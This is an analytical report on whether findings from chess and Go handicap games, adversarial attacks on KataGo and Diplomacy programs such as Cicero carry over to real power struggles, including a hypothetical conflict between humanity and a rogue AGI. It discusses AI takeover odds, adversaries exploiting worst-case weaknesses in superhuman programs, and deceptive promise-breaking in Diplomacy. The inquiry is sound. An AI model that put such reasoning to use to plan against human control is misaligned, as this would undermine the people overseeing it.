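# Do results from simplified strategic games transfer to real power struggles?

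## What would it mean for a game result to hold in a real power struggle?

People have long used strategic games such as chess, Go and Diplomacy as models of conflict. A game gives each side known pieces or territory, a list of legal moves and a rule that decides who has won, so researchers can play the same contest thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Nobody can do that with a war, a coup or two firms' fight over a market, so people draw on games when they argue about power struggles. A power struggle is a real contest in which parties try to gain lasting control over resources, territory or decisions at each other's expense. A game finding "transfers" if it also holds in a power struggle, and people disagree sharply about how often that happens.

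One such disagreement concerns AI. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can act competently in almost any domain) to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster such as Magnus Carlsen. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an essay by the amateur player titotal, reports that Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answers that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, given enough extra material (the pieces, stones, units or territory a player holds), and that an extra queen is enough. The evidence is a few games in which Stockfish started without its queen and usually lost, though reviewers on the forum LessWrong, where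 the essay appeared, later pointed out that a program built for such games plays them much better.

The reasoning behind the analogy is older than this exchange. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player cannot predict them but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument with Stockfish 17 and then extends it to AI systems that steer events in the world. That extension requires the world to be a domain in the way a chessboard is, only far more complex. Miles suggests something close to this in a podcast interview, Byford and Miles's *51. AGI Safety and Alignment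 with Robert Miles* (2021), where he proposes thinking of a general AI as a narrow one whose domain is physical reality. His conclusion there is milder than the chess line. He thinks a plan that relies on outwitting an AGI might work, but is too uncertain to rely on when the stakes are so high.

Confidence in Stockfish comes from its long record in games that began with equal armies. That record doesn't cover games in which Stockfish starts without its queen, so someone has to play those games to find out how it does. Here titotal's reply is persuasive, because it separates the question of who plays better from the question of who wins. It does not establish how large an advantage humanity would need, as titotal concedes.

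### What people try to learn from games

Miles and titotal are arguing about how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Chess players can study this with a handicap (in chess, "odds"), where the game starts deliberately unequal, for example without the stronger player's queen. The same question comes up whenever a small army faces a large one or a new firm takes on an established one.

Other people use games to learn which behavior wins, such as whether it helps to keep promises, form alliances or betray an ally at the right moment. Still others want to know which program, person or type of strategy is strongest, and expect the winner in the game to do well elsewhere.

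These uses call for different evidence. Measuring a trade-off between skill and resources requires varying both. Studying conduct requires a game in which players can make and break promises. Ranking contestants requires a wide range of opponents, because a contestant may easily beat one kind of player and struggle against another.

### Four games

In chess, two players with sixteen pieces each take turns to move. Each player aims for checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that it cannot escape. Both players see the whole board, and the only thing they can negotiate is a draw.

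In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Neither player has hidden information or anything to bargain over. A weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap.

Nine Men's Morris is a much smaller game, also for two players, with nine pieces a side and a board of 24 points. The players first place their pieces and then slide them along the lines. A player who gets three in a row removes an enemy piece, and a player with only two pieces left or no legal move loses. Here too, both players can see the whole board, and they have nothing to negotiate.

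Diplomacy differs from the other games. Up to seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. The first to hold a majority of the map's supply centres wins. There are no dice. An attack usually succeeds because other units support it, and those units can belong to another player. Everyone sees the map, but the players talk in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. They can negotiate over anything, and no rule requires them to keep their promises.

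The two-player games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) defines this formally for games in which both sides have the same options. If P(i, j) is the probability that player i beats player j, the game is symmetric and zero-sum when P(i, j) = 1 − P(j, i) for every pair, with 0.5 for a tie. Two players in such a game have no reason to cooperate, so we can learn very little from chess about whether honesty is a good strategy. In seven-player Diplomacy, two players can both gain at the expense of a third, even though the number of supply centres never changes. Real power struggles are even further from zero-sum, because a war can leave both sides poorer than a settlement would have, which gives enemies something to bargain about.

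### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of games that a player or strategy wins under one set of rules against one set of opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) reports that DeepNash, a program from the AI company DeepMind for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, won more than 97% of its games against other programs and 84% against expert humans on an online platform. The result also depends on how draws are counted. A player who wins five games out of ten and draws the rest has a win rate of 50% if draws count for nothing, and a score of 75% if each draw counts as half a win.

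Elo ratings use the half-point convention. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. For player A against player B:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the two players' ratings. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5 and A's expected score is about 0.76. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. titotal, with an estimated rating of 1100, was 1,753 points below Carlsen's 2853, so titotal's expected score was about 1/24,000.

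That last figure is an extrapolation, and titotal calls such estimates crude for very large gaps. The formula does fairly well closer to the middle of the scale. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, a little under the prediction. At much larger gaps, favourites did better than predicted, scoring well above 92%, the highest prediction the official method allowed. An older handbook from FIDE, the international chess federation, describes the formula as a close approximation to the federation's official tables.

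Elo has two limits that matter more for transfer. First, a rating only describes a player's standing among the opponents in one pool, because the scale has no natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) explains that adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction, and FIDE (2023) calls its own scale arbitrary. Nobody has a pool in which states or AI systems fight repeated wars against each other. Second, Elo can't represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

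Even when that assumption holds, the ratings can put players in the wrong order, as Bertrand and colleagues prove with a three-player case. Suppose, for illustration, that A wins 55% of games against B and 55% against C, while B wins 95% against C. When each plays the others once, A averages 1.10 points and B averages 1.40. Elo then ranks B above A because B beats C so often, even though A is the favourite against both. Anyone who used the ratings to forecast a fight between A and B would wrongly predict that B was more likely to win.

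### Four strengths of claim

Social scientists call the general problem external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses a standard textbook's definition, which is whether a causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. In titotal's games, the people were one amateur and one program, the setting was a chessboard, the treatment was a missing queen, and the outcome was a won or lost game. In a war between states, the people are governments and armies, the setting has loose rules or none, the treatment might be an advantage in factories or soldiers, and the outcome is control of a country. Because all four change at once, this is a harder case than the usual one in social science, where a researcher might ask whether a finding about students also holds for other adults.

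How much this matters depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that something is possible. For example, a single fair game is enough to show that a weaker chess player can beat a stronger one who starts with less material. That game also disproves any rule that the better player always wins. To apply this result to a power struggle, one still has to show that the weaker side could get a comparable advantage and would know how to use it.

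A claim of direction is about whether a factor helps or hurts, such as the claim that extra material raises a player's chances of winning. It transfers to a real power struggle if the factor works in much the same way there and nothing reverses its effect. Reversals occur even between games. An extra queen helps in chess, but in a seven-player game an early lead can unite the other six players against the leader.

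Ranking claims state which contestant or strategy does better, as in "DeepNash is better at Stratego than the human experts it played". For a ranking to transfer, the order has to stay the same under new rules, opponents and stakes. Size claims also state how much better, for instance that a queen is worth a certain number of Elo points to an amateur. For a size claim to transfer, the game and the struggle need a common scale, and none exists. An extra queen gave titotal 30% more material than Stockfish by the usual piece values, but titotal thinks 30% more people would be a far smaller advantage over an AGI, since human generals have often won battles while badly outnumbered. Political scientists similarly distinguish the sign of an effect from its magnitude, and generalizing the magnitude takes stronger assumptions.

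### Does winning at games carry over to the world?

Many people doubt that a game result would hold in a real power struggle, and their first objection is usually about the rules. Kasparov (2017) writes that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, while business, education and investing have no such tidy framework. Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI told Axios that a board game is a "highly controlled and limited setting", whereas in the world an AI system may see a person do something entirely new and have to work out why. Brenden Lake of New York University added that many of the top systems of the time would perform poorly if the rules or the shape of the board changed, unless they could retrain.

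Tuomas Sandholm, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the opposite view in the same article. He thinks games are necessary for learning to plan against adversaries and offer insights into negotiation for business, finance and defence. Sandholm runs two companies that work on this, so he has a stake in the answer. His claim also doesn't imply that the best player would win a war, even if the skills that win games are useful to a general.

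In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, two readers disagree about how much skill matters outside a game. One says that noughts and crosses has a low skill ceiling, the level beyond which more skill no longer improves results, because anyone who knows the game can draw against a perfect opponent. Chess has a higher ceiling, and the reader argues that the physical world offers so many more possible actions that even a small advantage in intelligence could be decisive. The other replies that the world is also chaotic. A brilliant meteorologist can hardly beat a layperson at forecasting the weather on one day a year from now, and a struggle for world domination may likewise happen only once. This seems right about single predictions but weaker as an argument about power struggles, which usually involve many decisions and give the more skilled side many chances to correct its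 mistakes. Neither reader has measured the real-world ceiling, and it can't be measured from chess.

Some of the other differences between chess and the world favour the AI, and some favour humans. Chess players take turns, so a fast thinker has to wait for a slow one. An AI that could act a thousand times while its opponent acted once would gain far more from its speed in a real conflict. But having more people on one side helps much more in a real conflict than in chess, where it makes almost no difference. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. Nobody has tested this guess, and even if it is right, the grandmasters would be pooling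 only their advice. They would still have sixteen pieces and one move per turn, whereas allies in a power struggle bring soldiers, money and land.

A chess player also cannot decline the game. Another commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* notes that a clever party with few resources would probably avoid open battle and look for allies, hide, deceive or gather strength in secret until the odds improved. A handicap game leaves out those choices because it starts with the unequal armies already facing each other.

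## How large a material advantage can skill overcome in chess and Go?

Handicap games are still a good way to measure how much material a skill gap is worth. Chess has the most results, and they changed a great deal once people built programs to play handicap games.

### titotal's games against Stockfish

titotal wanted to know how much material an amateur needs in order to beat Stockfish 14. The estimate of 1100 for titotal's own strength came from an online calculator, which converted ratings of 1200 in blitz (games of about five minutes a side) and 1600 in rapid (about fifteen minutes) on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so from an equal start the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. titotal took pieces off Stockfish's side in the site's board editor and played against its strongest setting, with a search depth of 22 moves and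 one second of thinking time.

At queen odds, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. Players conventionally count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so titotal began with 39 points against 30. Titotal planned to avoid risks and trade pieces at every opportunity, because an even trade increases a lead proportionally. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, and the lead grows from 30% to 50%. Trades also leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

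At two-bishop odds against Stockfish, titotal lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth. Rook odds went much worse, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. titotal thinks this is because a rook sits in the corner until late in the game, so the opening is practically played with equal material, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead before the extra rook came into play. With only an extra knight, titotal lost every game.

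| Handicap | titotal's lead in points | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 50 | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% | about 3900 |

The last column gives titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to do equally well against Stockfish from an equal start. These estimates are rough because some rest on very few games. Nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four are compatible with almost any rate. The figure for rook odds also looks too low. Under the Elo formula, a 2% score corresponds to a gap of about 680 points, which would make the equivalent rating about 2870.

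titotal concludes that some resource imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome. Miles's argument would have made it just as "obvious" that Stockfish could give an amateur a queen, and it couldn't. titotal also suggests that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one that had gone rogue. The chess games show at most that this kind of thing can happen.

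Material is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes estimates from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has given odds to many students. A knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is close to international master, the title below grandmaster. It is worth about 600 when Kaufman, rated about 2400, gives it to a student, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who lose so many pieces by accident that one more hardly matters. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player, when he played without his queen.

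### Why Stockfish plays badly from behind

Several readers on LessWrong objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that Stockfish's developers tune it for ordinary chess, in which both sides start with a queen. Another reader replied that Stockfish's search examines many lopsided positions to reject them. That is true, but a program can recognise a position as bad enough to avoid without being able to play it well.

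The more important objection is that Stockfish uses equilibrium play, choosing moves that are safe against a perfect opponent. An exploitative player would instead choose the moves that do best against the mistakes a particular kind of opponent makes.

In noughts and crosses, every first move leads to a draw if both players then play perfectly, so a player who expects perfect play has no reason to prefer one to another. But if the first player takes the centre, four of the eight possible replies are losing mistakes, and if the first player takes a corner, seven of the eight are. The corner is therefore the better choice against someone who replies at random.

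Stockfish picks the chess move that leads to the best position for it if both sides then play their strongest moves. When material is equal, this works well even against weak players, because any mistake they make leaves Stockfish better off than its search predicted. When Stockfish starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so the search can only rank moves by how badly or how slowly they lose. This ranking has little to do with how hard each move makes the game for a human opponent.

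For example, trading rooks when behind in material makes almost no difference against a perfect opponent, who would win anyway. Against an amateur, it gives up one of the few pieces that could still create threats. A trap, on the other hand, can be better against an amateur than Stockfish's search suggests. If the correct reply wins another pawn, the search counts the trap as the loss of a pawn, even if most amateurs would fall for it.

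Let V(m, r) be a program's chance of winning after its move m and the opponent's reply r. In equilibrium play, the program picks the move with the highest minimum V(m, r) over all replies. In exploitative play, it picks the move with the highest Σ p(r | m) V(m, r), where p(r | m) is the probability that this opponent answers m with r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move gives the program a 5% chance of beating an amateur, while a trap gives it an 80% chance if the amateur falls for it and 2% otherwise. If the amateur falls for it 40% of the time, the trap wins about 33% of the time (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.02). A program playing the equilibrium strategy would still choose the quiet move, because the trap has only a 2% chance against an opponent who avoids it.

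One reader had noticed the same thing when practising endgames against Stockfish. It often moved its king far away to delay checkmate, which left its other pieces undefended and made the win easy. Strong humans do not play this way against weaker ones. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, once played a series of fast online games in which he gave up his queen early every time, and he still reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com. He sometimes got a little in return for the queen, so his handicap was smaller than titotal's. Even so, Nakamura may well be better than Stockfish at beating amateurs when playing without a queen, although he would have almost no chance against Stockfish from an equal start.

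### Programs trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. It isn't stronger than Stockfish at ordinary chess. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) mentions that Stockfish won a match between the two in April 2025. But volunteers have spent years making versions of Leela that start games without some of their pieces.

Leela's developers first tried a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says that this worked well enough at small handicaps, but play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. Leela played especially badly without its bishops, because the network evaluated positions as if they were still there. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks later trained for specific odds were much stronger.

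According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who is not certain of the details, the odds networks train by playing against Maia, a set of networks that imitate human moves, so they learn which positions lead human-like opponents into mistakes. Until the developers changed the search, searching longer made these programs play worse. Beyond about 1,000 simulated continuations per move, the search found the perfect replies to its own best traps and therefore rejected those traps. One would expect this if equilibrium play is the problem.

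The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in the resulting style, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. He says the side that is behind often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by giving up two more pawns, to get winning chances.

Two matches at knight odds give an idea of how much the special training added. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares the results of David Navara and Awonder Liang, grandmasters with almost the same rating, in games of three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Navara scored four wins, one draw and one loss against the Contempt version in March 2024. Liang scored no wins, four draws and six losses against a specialised network in December 2024. Sixteen games by two different players is a small sample, but the change is very large.

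Only part of the improvement comes from predicting human mistakes. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the weaker army should avoid even trades against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal, who had the stronger army, sought trades for the same reason. Kaufman reports that the odds programs also do far better than normal ones when giving odds to programs trained on human games, and probably do somewhat better against traditional programs. So in titotal's games, Stockfish seems to have lacked skill at fighting from behind, both in general and against humans in particular.

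### Results at different speeds

Chess players write time limits as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move, so 3+2 means each player gets three minutes plus two seconds per move. Bullet games last about a minute a side, while classical games can last several hours. The Leela odds programs usually move within a second or two whatever the limit, so a slower game mostly helps the human. In the scores below, each draw counts as half a point.

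| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

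Most of these numbers come from Kaufman, who runs the programs on home computers and wants them to do well. But the games are public, and The Spectator also reported Nakamura's 14–2 defeat.

Nakamura played Leela at three handicaps. A bullet match at queen odds was drawn overall. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that at knight odds he won the first game, drew two of the others and lost thirteen. Players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 earlier games without a win. Kaufman expected rook odds to give Nakamura a close match, but Nakamura lost that one too, even with the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Leela had faster hardware by then, though Kaufman thinks this made only a modest difference.

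At classical speed, however, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, narrowly won an eight-game match against Leela at knight odds, played over three days. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman gave the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. One day after that match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 to the same program at the same handicap. Caruana was by far the stronger player, so Benjamin's better score is hard to explain without his longer thinking time. Leela also searched more positions per move after the third game against Benjamin, which may have helped it slightly against both players.

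The largest test at classical speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The human players had an average rating of 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces. Many of the humans were teenagers or young adults who may have been stronger than their official ratings. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws, and cheating was much harder than online. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, while some lost with 90% to 92%.

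The same program had a performance rating of 2909 at rook odds in blitz against grandmasters from the top 50. The two performances differ by about 600 points, though they were against different people. The gap is slightly larger than the usual estimate of how much better humans play at classical speed than in blitz, which is about 500 points.

In March 2026 the project tried a larger handicap: Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up one knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a strong online rating to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At a time limit of 3+0 or its equivalent, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then raised the limit to 3+1. Several more grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won 20–14 in total, although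 he lost more games than he won on his first day. A challenge at two-knight odds opened on 21 March, again at 3+0.

Some chess programmers are not convinced by blitz results. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that people make silly oversights at such speeds and asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely accept long games for small prizes, that cheating is harder to detect in long games, and that one can simply expect Leela's rating to be several hundred points lower in them. The Jerusalem games support that expectation. However, masters with an extra rook and an hour and a half each still lost more of those games than they won, which partly addresses Whittington's objection.

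### The rating needed to break even

Kaufman and the project have estimated how strong a human must be to score 50% at each handicap. The blitz figures in this table use Lichess ratings, which are generally higher than FIDE ratings.

| Handicap | Blitz (Lichess rating) | Classical (FIDE rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | no estimate |
| Queen for knight | 2800 | no estimate |
| Two knights | no estimate | about 2000 |
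| Rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Knight | 3200 | 2600 |

The blitz estimates for queen, rook and knight odds date from March 2025 and assume a 5+3 time control. Carlsen's Lichess rating was then 3131, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a blitz match with an extra knight. The classical estimates date from December 2025 and, except at rook odds, are based on very few games. The estimate for knight odds depends largely on Benjamin's match and a single game against an international master in Jerusalem.

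The table doesn't give a fixed exchange rate between material and skill. Leela Chess Zero once suggested about 70 Elo points for each point of material, but the blitz estimates for knight and queen odds differ by 650 Elo points for six points of material, or over 100 per point. Leela Chess Zero also argues that the textbook piece values only suit endgames, and that at the start of a game a knight is worth about three times as much as one particular pawn, a rook four times and a queen eight times. This fits titotal's experience that an extra rook was far less useful than two extra bishops.

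### Biases in the public games

By 6 December 2025 the odds programs had played just over a million games on Lichess, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds. Players weren't assigned to handicaps at random, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the statistics overstate Leela's strength. Once people win regularly, they get bored or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay because they find it interesting. Leela's quick replies also tempt players to move faster than they would against a human. One commenter adds that players resign too early, since the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts another one. The essay's rough guess is that these effects inflate its estimates of Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points.

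Individual players can also distort the figures. One user played more than a thousand games at the same handicap, which produced a visible spike in the graph for players rated 1400 to 1499.

Humans score better against Leela with practice. A commenter with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games at queen odds but was scoring above 50% after about 70 games. Xiong also said that earlier bullet games at queen odds had helped him win his prize. Leela does not adapt to individual opponents, so a person can study its habits. A typical score from the database therefore mixes first attempts with the results of long training. The first games would be more relevant to someone who gets only one attempt.

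### Handicaps in Go

Go is better suited to this kind of experiment because players can increase the handicap one stone at a time on a large board, whereas removing a chess piece changes the whole character of the game. One of titotal's readers reports from experience that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, can run on an ordinary computer, give the best players in the world three or four stones, and have an even game. The reader gives no match record, so this is weaker evidence than the Leela scores.

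KataGo's main developer explained in the same discussion that the program gets a little practice at this in training. Some of its training games start with handicap stones. In others, one side may search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides receive information about the difference. The side with more search learns to steer towards complicated positions, while the side with less learns to keep things simple. Since one network plays both sides, it also learns to avoid any narrow trick that works too well. KataGo therefore learns general ways to use a skill advantage, whereas Leela's odds networks learn specifically human mistakes.

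gwern predicted that material would count for less in Go than in chess. A game of Go is longer and the board is larger, so the better player has more chances to recover from a bad start by choosing a slightly better move again and again. This seems plausible, but the results so far can't confirm it. Nobody knows how many Go stones equal a knight, so three or four stones against a professional and a knight against a grandmaster are not comparable. gwern's own suggestion would help, which is to let a program play against itself and measure how much extra computation makes up for each missing piece. If researchers did this in both games, they could compare the costs.

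### Beating a superhuman program through one weakness

In handicap games a skilled player overcomes a lack of material, but in Go weak players have also beaten superhuman programs from an equal start. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* describes programs that researchers trained in 2022 solely to beat KataGo. The programs won regularly, although human amateurs could beat them. In their best-known trick, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Humans learned the trick and beat KataGo with it too.

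A team led by Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR AI then tried to make Go programs resistant to these attacks. KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions from the attacks, but a new adversary beat the updated version in 91% of games. The team next trained KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds, and the final attacker still won 81% of games. They also built a Go program using a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games. Gleave said the team could still beat the adversaries fairly easily themselves. When these figures appeared in July 2024, the study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

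David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. The worst cases matter if an opponent can find them. Here the researchers could train against a fixed copy of the program for as long as they liked, and losing had no consequences. Someone without such a copy would find it much harder to discover the weakness, though the human players show that others can use it once one person has discovered it.

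### Cycles and the skill ceiling

These results form a cycle, which Elo ratings can't represent. KataGo beats human amateurs, the adversarial programs beat KataGo, and the amateurs beat the adversarial programs.

Cycles are common in games. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), studied nine two-player games and compared the set of possible strategies to a spinning top. A strategy's height on the top is its general strength, and the width at that height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow among the very worst strategies and close to perfect play, and wide in between. A rating measures only height, so predicting whether A will beat B also requires knowing how their styles interact, unless the gap in strength is very large. The Go results show that even a very large rating gap does not guarantee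 that the higher-rated player will win.

In handicap games, which player is stronger also depends on the starting position and the opponent. Stockfish is the better program at ordinary chess, but Leela's odds networks are better when the program starts without its queen against a human. Blass similarly doubts that the best human player at normal chess would also be the best at bullet chess with huge odds.

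Near perfect play, cycles disappear and skill reaches its ceiling. In noughts and crosses this happens early, and skill cannot overcome a handicap. Suppose a perfect player lets the opponent place two marks before the game begins. The opponent takes the centre and a corner, which forces a block in the opposite corner, and then takes another corner to threaten two lines at once. The perfect player can block only one of them, so an opponent who knows this sequence always wins. No amount of intelligence can prevent the loss within the rules.

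gwern argues that something similar must hold at the top of any such game. As two players approach perfection, the material that the weaker one needs in order to draw level shrinks towards zero, because neither makes mistakes for the other to exploit. It follows that the ceiling depends on the opponent as well as on the game. Top programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, which suggests that there is little left to gain there. But Leela Chess Zero expects much faster progress in odds chess than in standard chess, since humans make plenty of mistakes and programs are still learning how to provoke them.

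### A threshold is only a lower bound

Ansari found in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that full-strength Stockfish is "quite easy to beat" when it starts without its queen. Under the same rules and with the same handicap, Ansari found the specialised Leela network ridiculously difficult in one-minute games, where a single mistake was enough to lose.

Against the queen-odds program, titotal would probably score far lower than against Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero rates the program at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Even at 2000, the Elo formula gives a player with titotal's rapid rating of 1600 an expected score of about 9%, whereas titotal won about 90% of games against Stockfish. The 9% is a prediction, and titotal might do better with practice. But the win rate against Stockfish reflects how badly Stockfish plays when it starts without a queen.

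A failed attempt at a handicap therefore shows only that this player could not overcome it. A better player or method may still succeed, so the results so far set only a lower bound on what skill can overcome. Kaufman recalls that about ten years earlier, the best program could barely give a knight to a player rated 2100 at classical speed. The current estimate is 2600. Leela's figures are also lower bounds, because it trained against an average of human play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that a future version could study its opponent's past games.

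titotal's more general claim survives all this. Someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess tried the Leela program that starts without both bishops and both knights, and beat it within about ten games. There is some amount of material that even a beginner can win with, against a program designed to prevent it. The chess results can't tell us where that point lies for an opponent that nobody has played yet, and every improvement since titotal's experiment has moved it in favour of the stronger player.

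## What do Diplomacy results say about alliances, honesty and betrayal?

Diplomacy players need each other from the start, unlike in handicap games of chess and Go, where players have no allies. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves 12 neutral ones, so nobody can win without taking centres from rivals. A player with more centres can build more units, but all units are equally strong, and a lone unit can't push another out of its province.

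### An attack that depends on a promise

Players overcome this problem with support orders, in which one unit adds its strength to another's move. The DeepMind paper *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) explains the rule with a dispute over Burgundy. Adding a promise to this example makes it a problem of trust.

France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont, next to Marseilles. Burgundy is empty, and both France and Germany want it. Italy has promised France that it will stay out of Marseilles.

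- If France only orders Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany sends Munich there too, the armies are equally strong and neither gets in.
- If France also orders Marseilles to support the move, France has a strength of two against one and takes Burgundy.
- If Italy breaks its promise and attacks Marseilles, the support no longer counts. The fight for Burgundy is one against one again, and France's move fails.

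If Italy breaks its promise, France can't react in time because orders are secret. The main drawback for Italy is that France will trust it less next turn. Germany can't keep France out of Burgundy without Italy's help, so it has a strong reason to ask Italy to break the promise.

### Strong players can make poor allies

A program can become very good at chess or Go by playing against itself. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of positions, some self-play methods eventually reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that this guarantee disappears once players can gain from cooperating. A program that has played only against copies of itself may learn habits that make no sense to human partners.

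The team, from the technology company Meta, had seen this happen with one of its self-taught programs. The program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly in games with several humans, even without conversation, because it didn't behave as potential allies expected. This matters for the chess analogy from the start of the report. If superhuman skill in two-player games doesn't carry over to a larger game with the same kinds of orders, it is hard to assume that it carries over to a war with many sides.

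DeepMind's programs, which also played without conversation, had a weakness like KataGo's. Anthony and colleagues tested how often a single adversary could beat six copies of the same program. An equally good player would win about one game in seven (14%), but the strongest adversaries won 48%.

### Cicero's league games

Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, it played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

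Cicero's two main parts are a planning module and a language model. The planning module predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. The researchers trained it through self-play but penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour. The language model, trained on 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages, then writes messages that fit the planned moves.

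To train the language model to write messages that matched its planned moves, the researchers needed to know which moves each human message implied. People sometimes lie or change their minds, so the moves they went on to make were not a reliable guide. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful, and used its predictions to label the messages.

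Cicero based its messages on the moves it currently planned to make. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to make Cicero as honest as possible and help it coordinate, although Cicero risked telling an enemy where it would attack. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful. In a test of 126 situations before any filtering, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that didn't receive the plan.

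Cicero's league results show that a program can do very well among people without routinely lying about its moves. Honesty may not explain its success, though, because Cicero was also an excellent tactician.

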